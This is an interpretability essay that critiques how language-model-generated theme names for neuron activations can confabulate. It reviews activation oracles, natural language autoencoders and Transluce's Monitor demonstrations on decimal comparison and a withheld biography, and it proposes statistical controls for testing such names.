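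The researchers present the method as a way to generate hypotheses, for which weak evidence can be good enough. To demonstrate it, they annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers looked at ten and judged two worth reporting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and groups about rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. The researchers suggest that the model was already planning to name a river, since it went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River".

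GPT-5.4's instructions favor graphs whose mechanism differs from what a knowledgeable person would expect, but a badly labelled group would also surprise that person. Searching a thousand graphs for surprises will therefore tend to select labelling mistakes along with discoveries, so the most surprising themes need the most checking.

### Describing a model without looking inside it

Other methods skip the labels and have one language model describe another's activations directly. The same question arises about where the words in the description come from, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly for these methods than for labels. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether the descriptions reveal anything the describing model couldn't have worked out from the input text.

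The two methods tested were Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes inserts an activation from the target model into a second model's run and has that model continue a prompt about it. LIT first trains the second model to answer questions about activations. The test questions asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, the same kind of model answered from the input text alone.

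With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both target and describer, LIT and the baseline were each right 64% of the time, and Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. With a Ministral model, the baseline was right 68% of the time, LIT 61%, and Patchscopes 27%. LIT beat the baseline on a couple of topics, such as athletes' sports, but good overall performance didn't require access to the target's internal state.

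A describer might do well by reconstructing the input text from the activations and then answering from that text. To test this, the researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the text, then had a model answer from the reconstruction. Its answers were right 79% to 82% of the time on the currency questions, compared with 79% for LIT, and it did somewhat worse than LIT on athletes' sports.

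In the most revealing experiment, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people, so that its training included facts the describer's didn't. When a person's attributes matched what their name suggested, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%. When a describer read the activations of the model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones the target had learned. In a third version, the attributes were invented too, and both methods scored zero on everything.

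They also tried the reverse, training only the describer on the made-up facts. A faithful description of the target would have contained none of them, but LIT's answers matched them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses could account for some of the matches, but they are unlikely to explain a rate of 45%. The describer apparently attributed facts from its own training to the target.

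A summarizer that receives the prompt is in much the same position when it names "Texas" on the Dallas question.

Still, a trained describer can evidently use the activations themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues, who trained models to describe Llama's features, also tested them on Llama's full activations. Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of itself had an average simulation score of about 0.50, compared with 0.34 at best for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B and 0.21 for Qwen3-8B. If general knowledge were all that mattered, the largest model should have scored highest. Part of the 8B model's advantage may reflect how the activations are encoded, because an extra step that aligned the 70B model's internal format with the 8B model's raised its score from 0.13 to 0.34.

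### Decoders that write fluent but false detail

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced oracles, which are language models trained to answer any question about another model's activations. In one demonstration, an oracle revealed the secret word that a model had been trained to hint at but never say. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can also do well by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that, which makes its successes hard to interpret.

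*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from them. Training rewards text that allows a good reconstruction, whether or not the text is true or even readable. The output stays in ordinary English because both copies are first trained on summaries written by Claude.

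These explanations helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model's processing kept returning to the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

The explanations also contain a lot of invented detail. On a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the Opus 4.6 version, claims about the general theme were correct 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about a named entity and 24% for finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur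 at several tokens, which they found were more often true.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in the four autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models. One judge read only the explanation and had to pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates. Another compared each claim in the explanation with the original text.

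| Target model | Picked the real continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation they take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

An explanation can point a reader to the right continuation almost perfectly even when most of its claims have no support. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", all wrong, but someone choosing among ten continuations would still learn that the passage concerned a person's real name. Some unsupported claims may accurately describe something the model inferred but the source text didn't state, though invented names like these are hard to defend that way.

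More training didn't help. When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders themselves, better reconstruction went along with more unsupported claims and worse writing. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own, larger models.)

Good reconstruction is poor evidence that a summary is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B that started from deliberately false summaries. By the end of training, 99.3% of its claims were implausible, yet it explained 68% of the variance in the activations, against 70% for the normal version, which started from sincere summaries. The paper suggests that a few correct fragments carry most of the information, above all the final token of the text, which even the false summaries usually quoted correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*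 (Blank et al., 2026) describes a similar result from an earlier decoder by Chalnev. The decoder's descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, which Chalnev took mainly as a sign that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good.

Feature detection has the same weakness. It tests whether a reader can use a description to pick out the right item, so a distinctive description can pass even if much of it is wrong.

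The most recent results are more hopeful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B either a document or the autoencoder's descriptions of activations from that document, and asked about the author's age group, the author's native language or the period when the text was written. For almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the question, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions. They had brought out information that the model held but couldn't report when it read the document directly. (The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far better than Qwen at inferring these things from the text alone, so the clues were in the document all along.)

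Bazzani and Mossing also made the descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones during a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. A summarizer instructed to avoid mistakes will probably drift in a similar way, towards names like "various contexts" that are accurate but too vague to be useful.

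*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) restricts what the decoder receives. An encoder compresses the activations into a small number of active concepts, and the decoder has to predict the upcoming text from those. A builder can at least check which concepts an answer relied on, much as a Monitor user can open a theme and look at its neurons.

In the best test so far, none of this helped explain a model's behavior. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviors from ordinary conversations and measured how they changed when the prompt changed. In one conversation, Gemma misstated the range of a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the number of wrong responses from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30.

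An AI agent then had to predict whether such edits would matter. It could read the conversation, and in some runs it could also consult an Activation Oracle, a Natural Language Autoencoder or a list of the 15 most active features at chosen tokens, with their labels. The agent predicted no better with any of these tools than with the conversation alone. The tools changed its predictions, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior but almost never connected them. The autoencoder's text stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

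The labelled features in this test are close to what a theme panel shows, but without the grouping and the summary. A summarizer could make them easier to read, but it could also fill in the missing causal link with a guess.

### Names for lists with nothing in common

The most direct way to learn whether a summarizer invents themes is to give it lists that have none. Biologists have tried this with genes. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, asked five language models to name the function shared by a set of genes and to state their confidence. They told each model to answer "System of unrelated proteins" if it had zero confidence.

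The researchers used 100 real gene sets from a curated database. For each one, they also made a set with half its genes random and another with all its genes random. GPT-4 named 98% of the real sets with medium or high confidence and declined to name 87% of the fully random ones. Gemini Pro and Mixtral were about as good as GPT-4 at naming real sets, but they were falsely confident about random ones. A model's success at naming good groups is therefore weak evidence that it can recognize bad ones. These models are old, and newer ones may well do better, but a builder still has to test the particular summarizer used in the panel.

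The half-random sets are probably closer to what a panel produces. Most of the models, including GPT-4, became less confident about them, but the standard statistical test usually still found a significant function because half of the genes shared one. GPT-4 could also identify members that didn't fit. For one cluster of 13 proteins, it proposed "Endosomal Sorting and Trafficking" and noted that two of them, REN and SNRPA1, weren't directly related to it.

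GPT-4 also used the option to decline on real data. Given 300 gene sets from laboratory experiments, it confidently named 133 and declined to name the rest. Without that option, it would presumably have named all 300, and biologists would have had no easy way to tell which 133 deserved attention.

People also decline to name some clusters. In *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models* (2024), reviewers asked to name clusters of short biographies answered "None" more often for clusters made at random than for those from the best method.

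These results apply better to some panels than to others. Tools that group units by their effects, such as ADAG, can produce groups whose labels have little in common, and a summarizer that leaves such groups unnamed would be a safeguard. But this safeguard can't filter out themes that arise by chance in Monitor. If three Bible labels end up together by accident, they still share a theme, and even an accurate summarizer should name it.

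### Three controls

A builder can test a summarizer with three controls that require only extra calls to a language model and no more access to the examined model than the panel already has.

The most important precaution is to hide the prompt from the summarizer. It should name each cluster from the labels alone, and those labels shouldn't depend on the prompt. To see how much the prompt would have contributed, the builder can make a separate call that includes the prompt and answer but no labels, and ask which concepts the model probably used. Any theme on that list would have looked convincing without any neuron data, so its fit with the conversation isn't evidence that the model used it. "Texas" would certainly be on the list for the Dallas question. "September 11 attacks" might well be on the list for the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11, because recent language models may have read about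 that example.

Hiding the prompt makes ambiguous words like "capital" a problem again. One solution is to fix the name first, then give the prompt to a second call that can only choose between existing senses of a word. Occasionally running the summarizer with the wrong prompt also helps. If it is given labels from a question about decimals and a prompt about gardening, and it produces a gardening theme, the name is coming from the prompt.

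For the second control, the builder mixes the real groups with random sets of neurons that match them in number, layer and approximate activity, and gives them all to the summarizer. Drawing the random sets from neurons active on the same prompt makes the test hardest, but some of those neurons may share a real theme, so a second batch should come from unrelated prompts. A person who doesn't know which groups are real then rates how well each name fits its labels and the conversation. If the names of random sets seem to fit almost as often as those of real groups, users can't rely on their sense that a theme looks right.

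Testing more random sets puts a tighter limit on how often the summarizer might name them. If it names none of 20 random sets, its true naming rate could still be up to 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 60 sets and no names, the limit falls to about 5%.

The third control is to let the summarizer answer "no common theme". The instructions should present this as a normal answer, and the random sets will show whether the summarizer ever uses it. A summarizer that always gives this answer would pass the random test, so it's also worth checking that it still names groups known to be good. For mixed groups, it should list the labels that don't fit, so the panel can display "September 11 attacks (5 of 7 labels)" instead of a name that seems to cover all seven.

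When the summarizer gives no name to a group, the panel should still show that group. Seven strongly active neurons without a common theme may have produced the answer, and a user who sees only the named groups would not think to look at them.

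## Two worked cases from Monitor: a number comparison and a withheld biography

Transluce introduced Monitor with demonstrations on puzzling answers from Llama. In one, Llama answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. In another, it answered that it didn't know who Nicholas Carlini is, although he is a prominent computer security researcher. Monitor displayed themes that seemed to explain both answers, and Transluce then changed some of the neurons to see whether the answers changed. These tests make the demonstrations much better evidence than the themes alone, but readers could easily draw conclusions that go beyond what Transluce tested.

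### Dates, gravity and Bible verses

On the question about 9.8 and 9.11, Monitor's themes include the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses. All of them are obviously connected to the digits. Americans write September 11 as 9/11, falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 meters per second squared, and 9:8 and 9:11 could be verses from the same chapter.

The themes suggest an appealing explanation for the mistake. September 11 comes after September 8, and verse 11 comes after verse 8. If Llama treats the numbers as dates or as chapter and verse, then 9.11 comes later, and the model may be confusing "later" with "larger". (Gravity doesn't fit this explanation, since it gives no reason to put 9.11 above 9.8.)

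Transluce zeroed the 500 neurons whose labels best match "bible verses" and counted how many of 1,280 number comparisons Llama then got right. It repeated the test with neurons for other themes that Monitor had surfaced, and with random neurons.

| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Themes surfaced by Monitor (range) | 55–76% |
| "Bible verses" | 76% |
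| Themes combined | 79% |

Transluce reports the combined result as 79% in its table but 77% in its text. The difference is only about 26 comparisons, but it affects how to interpret the result. A score of 77% would be one point above the Bible neurons alone, which could easily be chance, while 79% would be weak evidence that the other themes add to the effect.

The main improvement, 21 points, is too large to be luck. If the comparisons are independent, a rate of 55% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and trying ten useless themes and reporting the best would typically produce a gain of about 2 points. So the neurons that Transluce picked by their labels affect how Llama answers these questions. Huang and colleagues got a weaker result with GPT-2 XL, where choosing neurons by their labels mostly worked no better than choosing them at random.

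This doesn't show that Llama treats the numbers as Bible verses. Zeroing the neurons has the same effect whatever they respond to, and neurons often fire on text that doesn't fit their labels. Transluce also selected the 500 neurons by label (the database has nearly 4,000 related to the Bible), not by activity, so they aren't the same set as the neurons grouped under the theme on the panel. Many of them may have been barely active on the question.

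Transluce itself offers other explanations. Too many concepts might be active at once, in which case silencing some of them could help regardless of what they are about. The neurons might also be polysemantic. Bible references are full of number pairs joined by a punctuation mark, so a neuron that responds to this pattern could have many verses among its strongest exemplars and get a label about the Bible. Zeroing it would then help because of what it does with the pattern, not because of any link to scripture. The result might also be overfitted, because the same examples were used to choose the neurons and measure the gain. Luck in picking the best theme can't explain a gain of 21 points, but the gain might still be specific to these numbers or this wording of the question.

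Different changes in the answers can also produce the same average. Suppose the number with fewer digits is larger in half of the comparisons, as with 9.8 and 9.11, and the number with more digits is larger in the other half, as with 9.8 and 9.85. In this invented example, Llama starts with 30% correct on the first half and 80% on the second, which averages 55%. If zeroing the neurons raises the first figure to 72% and leaves the second unchanged, the average is 76% and Llama has become better at comparing decimals. The average is also 76% if the figures become 100% and 52%, but in that case Llama has mostly switched from favoring longer numbers to favoring shorter ones. Reporting the two halves separately would show which change had occurred.

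### The theme that did nothing

Monitor also showed a theme about climbing, but silencing its neurons had no useful effect. This contrast with the Bible theme is less helpful than it first looks, because the climbing neurons may well respond to American climbing grades, in which 5.11 is harder than 5.8. If Llama errs by reading decimals as entries in another numbering system, climbing grades should cause the mistake just as verses do. A user who saw only the panel could have built an equally convincing explanation around climbing.

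The result counts a little against the idea that silencing any active concept helps. It doesn't prove that the climbing neurons play no part, because other neurons can compensate for ablated ones. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied this compensation on true-or-false questions. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a slightly older model, one neuron carried about 53% of the total effect on the verdict. Another neuron, five layers later, pushed weakly against the correct verdict. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the first neuron's signal, the later neuron pushed less against the correct verdict and then began to push toward it.

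Ahmad and colleagues call such units counterweights. Across four models, 52 of the 81 later units they tested were counterweights, although they chose those units for their connection to words about truth and falsity. They argue that the opposition is always present and that ablation only releases it. If the climbing neurons also have counterweights, zeroing the climbing neurons could leave accuracy unchanged even if they had been pushing Llama towards the wrong answer.

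### Why random neurons are a weak control

Zeroing random neurons left accuracy at 54% to 57%, but this is weak evidence that the Bible neurons are special. Transluce drew the random neurons uniformly from the whole model, most neurons are nearly silent on any one prompt, and setting a silent neuron to zero changes almost nothing. If 2% of Llama's neurons were strongly active on the question, a random set of 500 would contain about 10 of them. If the Bible set contained 100, zeroing it would remove roughly ten times as much activity, and the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the larger disturbance.

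Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, give an extreme example in the same model. They looked for neurons, counting attention channels as neurons too, that stay highly active across four very different prompts, and found 90 out of about 1.2 million. Zeroing those 90 reduced Llama's scores to zero on all four of their benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, coding and multilingual problems. Zeroing 90 random neurons had little effect, with the mathematics score falling from 49.6% to 48.6%. Much larger random sets didn't reproduce the collapse either, so drawing more random neurons wouldn't have fixed Transluce's control.

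Zeroing the Bible neurons made the answers better, so they must be different from those 90 units. But the harmlessness of silencing random neurons is clearly a poor guide to the effect of silencing active ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, so zeroing neurons that are normally far from zero can itself disturb the computation.

An activity-matched control avoids much of this problem by comparing the chosen neurons with others that are about as active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used one in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* to study how Llama-3.3-70B recovers when researchers steer it off topic. Sometimes the model interrupts itself with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returns to the question. When the researchers set 26 features that seemed to be involved to zero, the share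 of responses with a successful recovery fell from 3.8% to 2.8%.

For the control, the researchers drew three sets of 26 random features that fired about as often and as strongly as the originals, then replayed the same prompts with the same random seeds. Recoveries rose slightly to 4.2%, within the margin of error, so disturbing 26 active features was not enough to reduce recoveries. The researchers had found the original features using the original prompts, so they also repeated the main test on 20 new prompts. Recoveries again fell by 30% to 45%.

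McKenzie and colleagues originally called their features "off-topic detectors", but about half of them were at least as active on text that stayed on topic. Some had labels about document formatting or academic acknowledgments. Their paper now uses the vaguer name "self-correction-associated", and the old name remains only in figures and code. Similarly, Transluce's result would support a name like "neurons that affect decimal comparisons" better than "Bible verses".

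A builder can also match how much the ablation removes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does this for features, and the same idea works for neurons. A neuron with activation $a_i$ adds $a_i w_i$ to the model's internal state, where $w_i$ is a fixed list of weights. If $T$ is the set under test, the builder adds random neurons to a control set $R$ until

$$\left|\,\Big\|\sum_{i \in R} a_i w_i\Big\| - \Big\|\sum_{i \in T} a_i w_i\Big\|\,\right| \le \tau\,\Big\|\sum_{i \in T} a_i w_i\Big\|,$$

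where $\tau$ is a small tolerance such as 5%. The two ablations then remove contributions of about the same size. Since neurons in different layers can have quite different effects, it makes sense to do the matching layer by layer.

For the decimal comparison, the most useful control sets would contain neurons that are equally active on the digits but have labels unrelated to the Bible. If zeroing those neurons also raised accuracy to around 76%, the Bible label would add nothing to the explanation, and the idea that too many active concepts cause the mistake would be much more plausible. If accuracy stayed near 55%, the Bible set would contain neurons with a particular role in the mistake, though that role might still be to respond to two numbers with a mark between them.

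### Explanations without dates or verses

A simpler explanation for the mistake is that the model compares the digits after the decimal point as if they were whole numbers. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) shows another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, making the same mistake with its working written out. It correctly writes that both numbers start with 9, then writes that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. This is one answer from a different model, and written working isn't always a faithful account of what a model computes, but the working here reaches the wrong answer without any mention of a date or a verse.

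The way models split text into tokens could encourage this. Llama 3 has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so it probably receives the digits after the two decimal points as the tokens "11" and "8". The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) classifies the similar claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 as a tokenization artifact, arguing that the model fails to convert the written number into a representation that preserves its size.

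*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) studied how the related model Llama 3 8B represents whole numbers. Probes trained on its internal state recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time, but almost never recovered the value directly. When the model compared two numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong 6% of the time if they differed in the units, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. A model that compared values should have made the most errors when the units differed, because those numbers are closest.

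Such a representation could explain the mistake with decimals, though Levy and Geva leave fractions to future work. Whole numbers line up at the right, so 11 has a 1 in the tens place where 8 has nothing, and 11 is larger. Decimals line up at the point, so the correct comparison is between 8 tenths and 1 tenth. A model that reused its whole-number digits after a decimal point would therefore choose 9.11. The researchers found some evidence that the model uses these digits. When they added five to one of them inside the model, the output changed exactly as intended 10% to 15% of the time, and about half of the outputs were close.

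The model might also encode which number is larger but still answer incorrectly. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as $5.7 \times 10^2$ and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly 55% of the time, but a simple classifier trained on its internal state picked out the larger number 95% of the time. If the same is true of 9.8 and 9.11, the Bible neurons might interfere with stating a comparison that Llama has already made correctly, even if they have nothing to do with the Bible.

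These results don't directly apply to 9.8 and 9.11, because the models in the study compared numbers in the same notation, as these are, with 100% accuracy. The test set evidently didn't capture whatever makes this pair hard. Yuchi and colleagues also say that their classifiers show what a model represents but not what it uses.

They also noticed that two of the models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always gave the second number as the answer. A model that does this would get "9.8 or 9.11" wrong and seem to misunderstand decimals. Asking every question in both orders would rule this out.

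The explanations also make different predictions, which a builder could test without changing any neurons. No month has 45 days, so treating numbers as dates shouldn't cause a mistake on 23.8 and 23.45. That pair could still be verses, since chapter 23 of Luke has more than 45 verses. But no book of the Bible has 230 chapters, so 230.8 and 230.45 can be neither dates nor verses. If Llama is just as likely to get that pair wrong, that would support the whole-number explanation over the other two.

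### A mistake that depends on the format

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the same mistake in the same model depends on how the question is laid out. Llama chose 9.11 when the question came between "Q:" and "A:", and almost always did so in its normal chat format. It chose 9.8 when the question was followed only by "Answer:".

This is a problem for the explanations based on dates and verses, because the numbers are the same in every format. Either the format determines whether Llama treats them as verses, or something else determines the answer. Transluce could easily have checked whether the Bible neurons are just as active in the plain format, where Llama answers correctly. If they are, their activity can't be enough to cause the mistake.

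Sandoval then tried to repair the answer. Copying the output of layer 10's attention from the plain prompt into the question-and-answer prompt made Llama choose 9.8, and copying in the other direction made it choose 9.11. Doing the same at layer 9 or 11 didn't work. Sandoval reports that any 8 of layer 10's 16 even-numbered attention heads are enough for the repair, while the odd-numbered ones never help, and concludes that even heads handle numerical comparison.

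The evidence for this is much weaker than it looks. The paper reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, with a confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. But the model ran at temperature zero, so it always picks its most likely next token. Repeating a prompt should therefore give the same answer every time, which makes a thousand trials little better than one. Testing whether the repair works in general requires many different pairs of numbers, and the paper has five. The table compares the paper's results in the question-and-answer format with what each explanation predicts.

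| Pair | Dates | Chapter and verse | Whole numbers | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | no prediction | wrong | wrong | right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Each explanation predicts a mistake on at least two pairs that Llama got right, so at best it describes a tendency that something else can override. Both of Llama's mistakes involve a number ending in .11, which may be a coincidence in such a small sample.

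The repair worked on 9.8 and 9.11 but failed on 10.9 and 10.11, the only other pair that needed it. An appendix nevertheless lists four of the five pairs as successes.

Other parts of the paper also conflict. The main text says the question-and-answer prompt always fails, but the appendix prints it as the one that reliably gives the correct answer. One figure shows single even heads repairing the mistake, while the text says that seven or fewer never do. Sandoval also reports testing every combination of up to 16 even or 16 odd heads 50 times each, which would take more than 6.5 million runs, but the paper describes its total as more than 3,000 trials. In a comparison of six models, the paper gives error rates such as 95% and 25% from 10 runs each, though 10 runs can only produce multiples of 10%.

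The split between even and odd heads would be surprising anyway, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary and nothing in Llama's design treats even ones differently. The copying may also be unreliable. The prompts have different lengths, and Sandoval copied values position by position up to the end of the shorter one, so the same position could hold different words in the two prompts.

The paper also names features the way Monitor names themes. Layer 10 supposedly contains a "magnitude comparator" and a "decimal handler", which compete with a "Q&A detector". These names make the mechanism sound well understood, but Sandoval acknowledges that they come from activation patterns and that nobody has checked them by intervening on the features. Anyone who rejects "Bible verses" as an explanation has the same reason to be wary of "magnitude comparator". The observation about formats, which anyone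 with access to the model can check in a few minutes, is more useful than the proposed mechanism.

### Follow-up work and a user's experiment

Neither Transluce's ablation nor Sandoval's repair appears to have been independently replicated. In the closest follow-up, *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) used Transluce's tools on 54 moral questions. Some of the most prominent themes repeated words from the question's setting, such as the mechanism in a trolley problem. The researchers note that a theme's title is a generated summary that nobody checks against any neuron's activations. They didn't change any neurons, and they leave open whether the themes influence Llama's moral judgments.

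Demonstrations also tend to show cases where a tool worked. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes its interpretability research, call the cases they chose to highlight "undoubtedly a biased sample". Transluce's examples are probably biased too, and the successes that users report probably more so.

One user described such a success in a comment on Transluce's launch announcement. Llama had said there were zero "rs" in "berry", and Monitor showed themes about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. The user reported no control, so silencing other active neurons might have worked equally well. If the rupee explanation is right, asking how many times the letter R appears should also fix the answer, which can be tested without access to neurons.

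### What Llama knows about Nicholas Carlini

In the other demonstration, Llama responds that it doesn't know who Nicholas Carlini is, while Monitor shows an active theme about cybersecurity. The question doesn't mention computers, so the theme presumably comes from the name. The natural conclusion is that Llama has information about Carlini and is withholding it. When Transluce steered the neurons, Llama named the right field, but it also said that Carlini is interested in poker, which Transluce couldn't confirm.

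The correct field is weaker evidence than it seems, because strengthening neurons about cybersecurity makes a model more likely to talk about cybersecurity, whoever the question is about. A researcher could measure how much this matters by applying the same steering to questions about invented people.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that Llama's weights encode Carlini's field, and that if they do, steering makes the model state it 95% of the time. If the same steering also makes the model describe 80% of invented people as security researchers, the correct answer Transluce got raises the probability that the weights encode his field from 30% to only 34%. If it does so for just 5% of them, the same answer raises the probability to 89%.

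The theme that appeared before any steering is more informative, because Transluce hadn't yet pushed the model towards the topic, but it also needs a comparison. If Monitor shows a cybersecurity theme for only 2 of 100 invented names, its appearance for Carlini is evidence that the name matters, whereas
if it shows one for 40, the theme may come from the form of the question. The names of other people called Carlini are also worth including, because part of the name might be enough to activate the neurons.

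Even a theme that appears only for the full name may reflect association rather than knowledge. "Nicholas Carlini" could have appeared near words about security many times in Llama's training data without Llama learning anything definite about him. The name would then activate cybersecurity neurons, and "I don't know who that is" would be a fairly honest answer. Similarly, a person can sense that a name belongs to a musician without being able to say what the musician plays.

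Hidden knowledge is still a realistic possibility. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examined questions that several models had answered wrongly. In 27% to 31% of these failures, a trained probe could still find the right answer in the model's internal state. The same kind of probe trained on randomized labels appeared to find it in 10% to 15% of failures, so part of the apparent knowledge came from the method. The paper's other decoding methods agreed only partly on which answers were present. These models also gave wrong answers, whereas Llama declined to answer, and the reasons could be different.

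Llama might have withheld the biography because it recognized Carlini's name well enough to activate cybersecurity neurons but not well enough to suppress a refusal. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) suggests how this could happen, reporting that a model suppresses "can't answer" features when it recognizes a name. Llama's training may also have taught it to avoid describing people who could be private individuals. In either case, steering might work by weakening the refusal, after which Llama could produce a biography for anyone, including people who don't exist.

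If Llama has information about Carlini himself, it should include facts that can't be inferred from his field. A researcher could test this by writing 20 true statements about his papers, employers and co-authors, and pairing each with an equally plausible false one based on another security researcher. The researcher would then measure, without steering, which statement in each pair Llama assigns a higher probability. A model with information only about the field should get about 10 right, and would get 18 or more by chance only about once in 5,000 tests. Repeating the test with an invented name in place of Carlini's would show whether the true statements simply sound more plausible.

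The poker claim could be more revealing than the correct field, because an interest in poker doesn't follow from working in security. If it's true, and the same steering doesn't make Llama attribute that hobby to other people, Llama probably learned it from text about Carlini. If it's false, the steering produced an invented detail along with a correct one, and a user who didn't know about Carlini couldn't have told them apart.

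## Testing a theme by changing its neurons

Zeroing the "Bible verses" neurons improved Llama's decimal comparisons but didn't show whether those neurons had anything to do with the Bible. Changing neurons tests a theme's name only if the name implies a result that other explanations don't. ADAG, which groups neurons by their inputs and effects, is useful for this kind of test because Arora and colleagues changed the groups' neurons after naming the groups. Some groups behaved as their names implied, and others did the opposite.

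### The procedure, in order

Before changing any neurons, the researcher should write down what they expect to happen if the theme's name is accurate, including the smallest change that would count as an effect. Otherwise, a vague name can be made to fit many results afterwards. For "September 11 attacks" on the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the prediction might be that removing the neurons makes Llama more likely to choose 9.8, that doubling them makes it less likely, and that neither change affects a comparison of 5.8 and 5.12. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, go further and ask researchers to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and explain what changes if it fails. They found no section listing such assumptions in any of ten interpretability papers, although they picked the papers themselves.

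The next step is to ablate the group and then amplify it, measuring the same output both times. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation as evidence that the model needs a component on a given set of prompts, and steering as evidence that the component can produce an effect in a given context. Doing both also exposes a common false positive, since the model may just be sensitive to any disturbance there if ablation and amplification push the output in the same direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that steering effects depend heavily on strength, layer and prompt, so intermediate strengths are worth trying too.

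A comparison with a matched group of neurons then checks whether any equally large disturbance would have had the same effect. Matching the neurons by activity is a good start, but it can't show whether they carry anything specific to the question. For example, in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), zeroing 12 selected neurons in a small Qwen model reduced its preference for the right answer on two-option questions about capitals by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had nearly the same effect on rephrased and new questions, so a panel could easily have presented those neurons as a "capital cities" theme.

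Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with the values they took on other capital questions, and almost nothing changed. The activations were about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions, so they probably didn't determine which city the model chose. Zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on. A builder could run the same control on the "September 11 attacks" group by inserting its activations from the question about 5.8 and 5.12. If an association with the attacks causes the mistake, this should help about as much as zeroing does. If only zeroing helps, the neurons probably carry a signal common to both questions.

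The outputs also have to stay coherent, because a model that produces nonsense will stop giving its original answer too. Reading some of them can help catch fluent responses that ignore the question.

Finally, the researcher repeats the test on prompts that weren't used to find the theme, which should include some that involve the concept and some that don't. An effect that appears only on the original prompt may be a coincidence, but one that appears on every prompt suggests that the theme's name is too specific, as Yavuz's 12 neurons show.

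### Names that held up on capital cities

On the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% as its next token. Arora and colleagues zeroed 25 groups one at a time. Most had little effect, but three stood out. ("Not" marks a group that suppresses something.)

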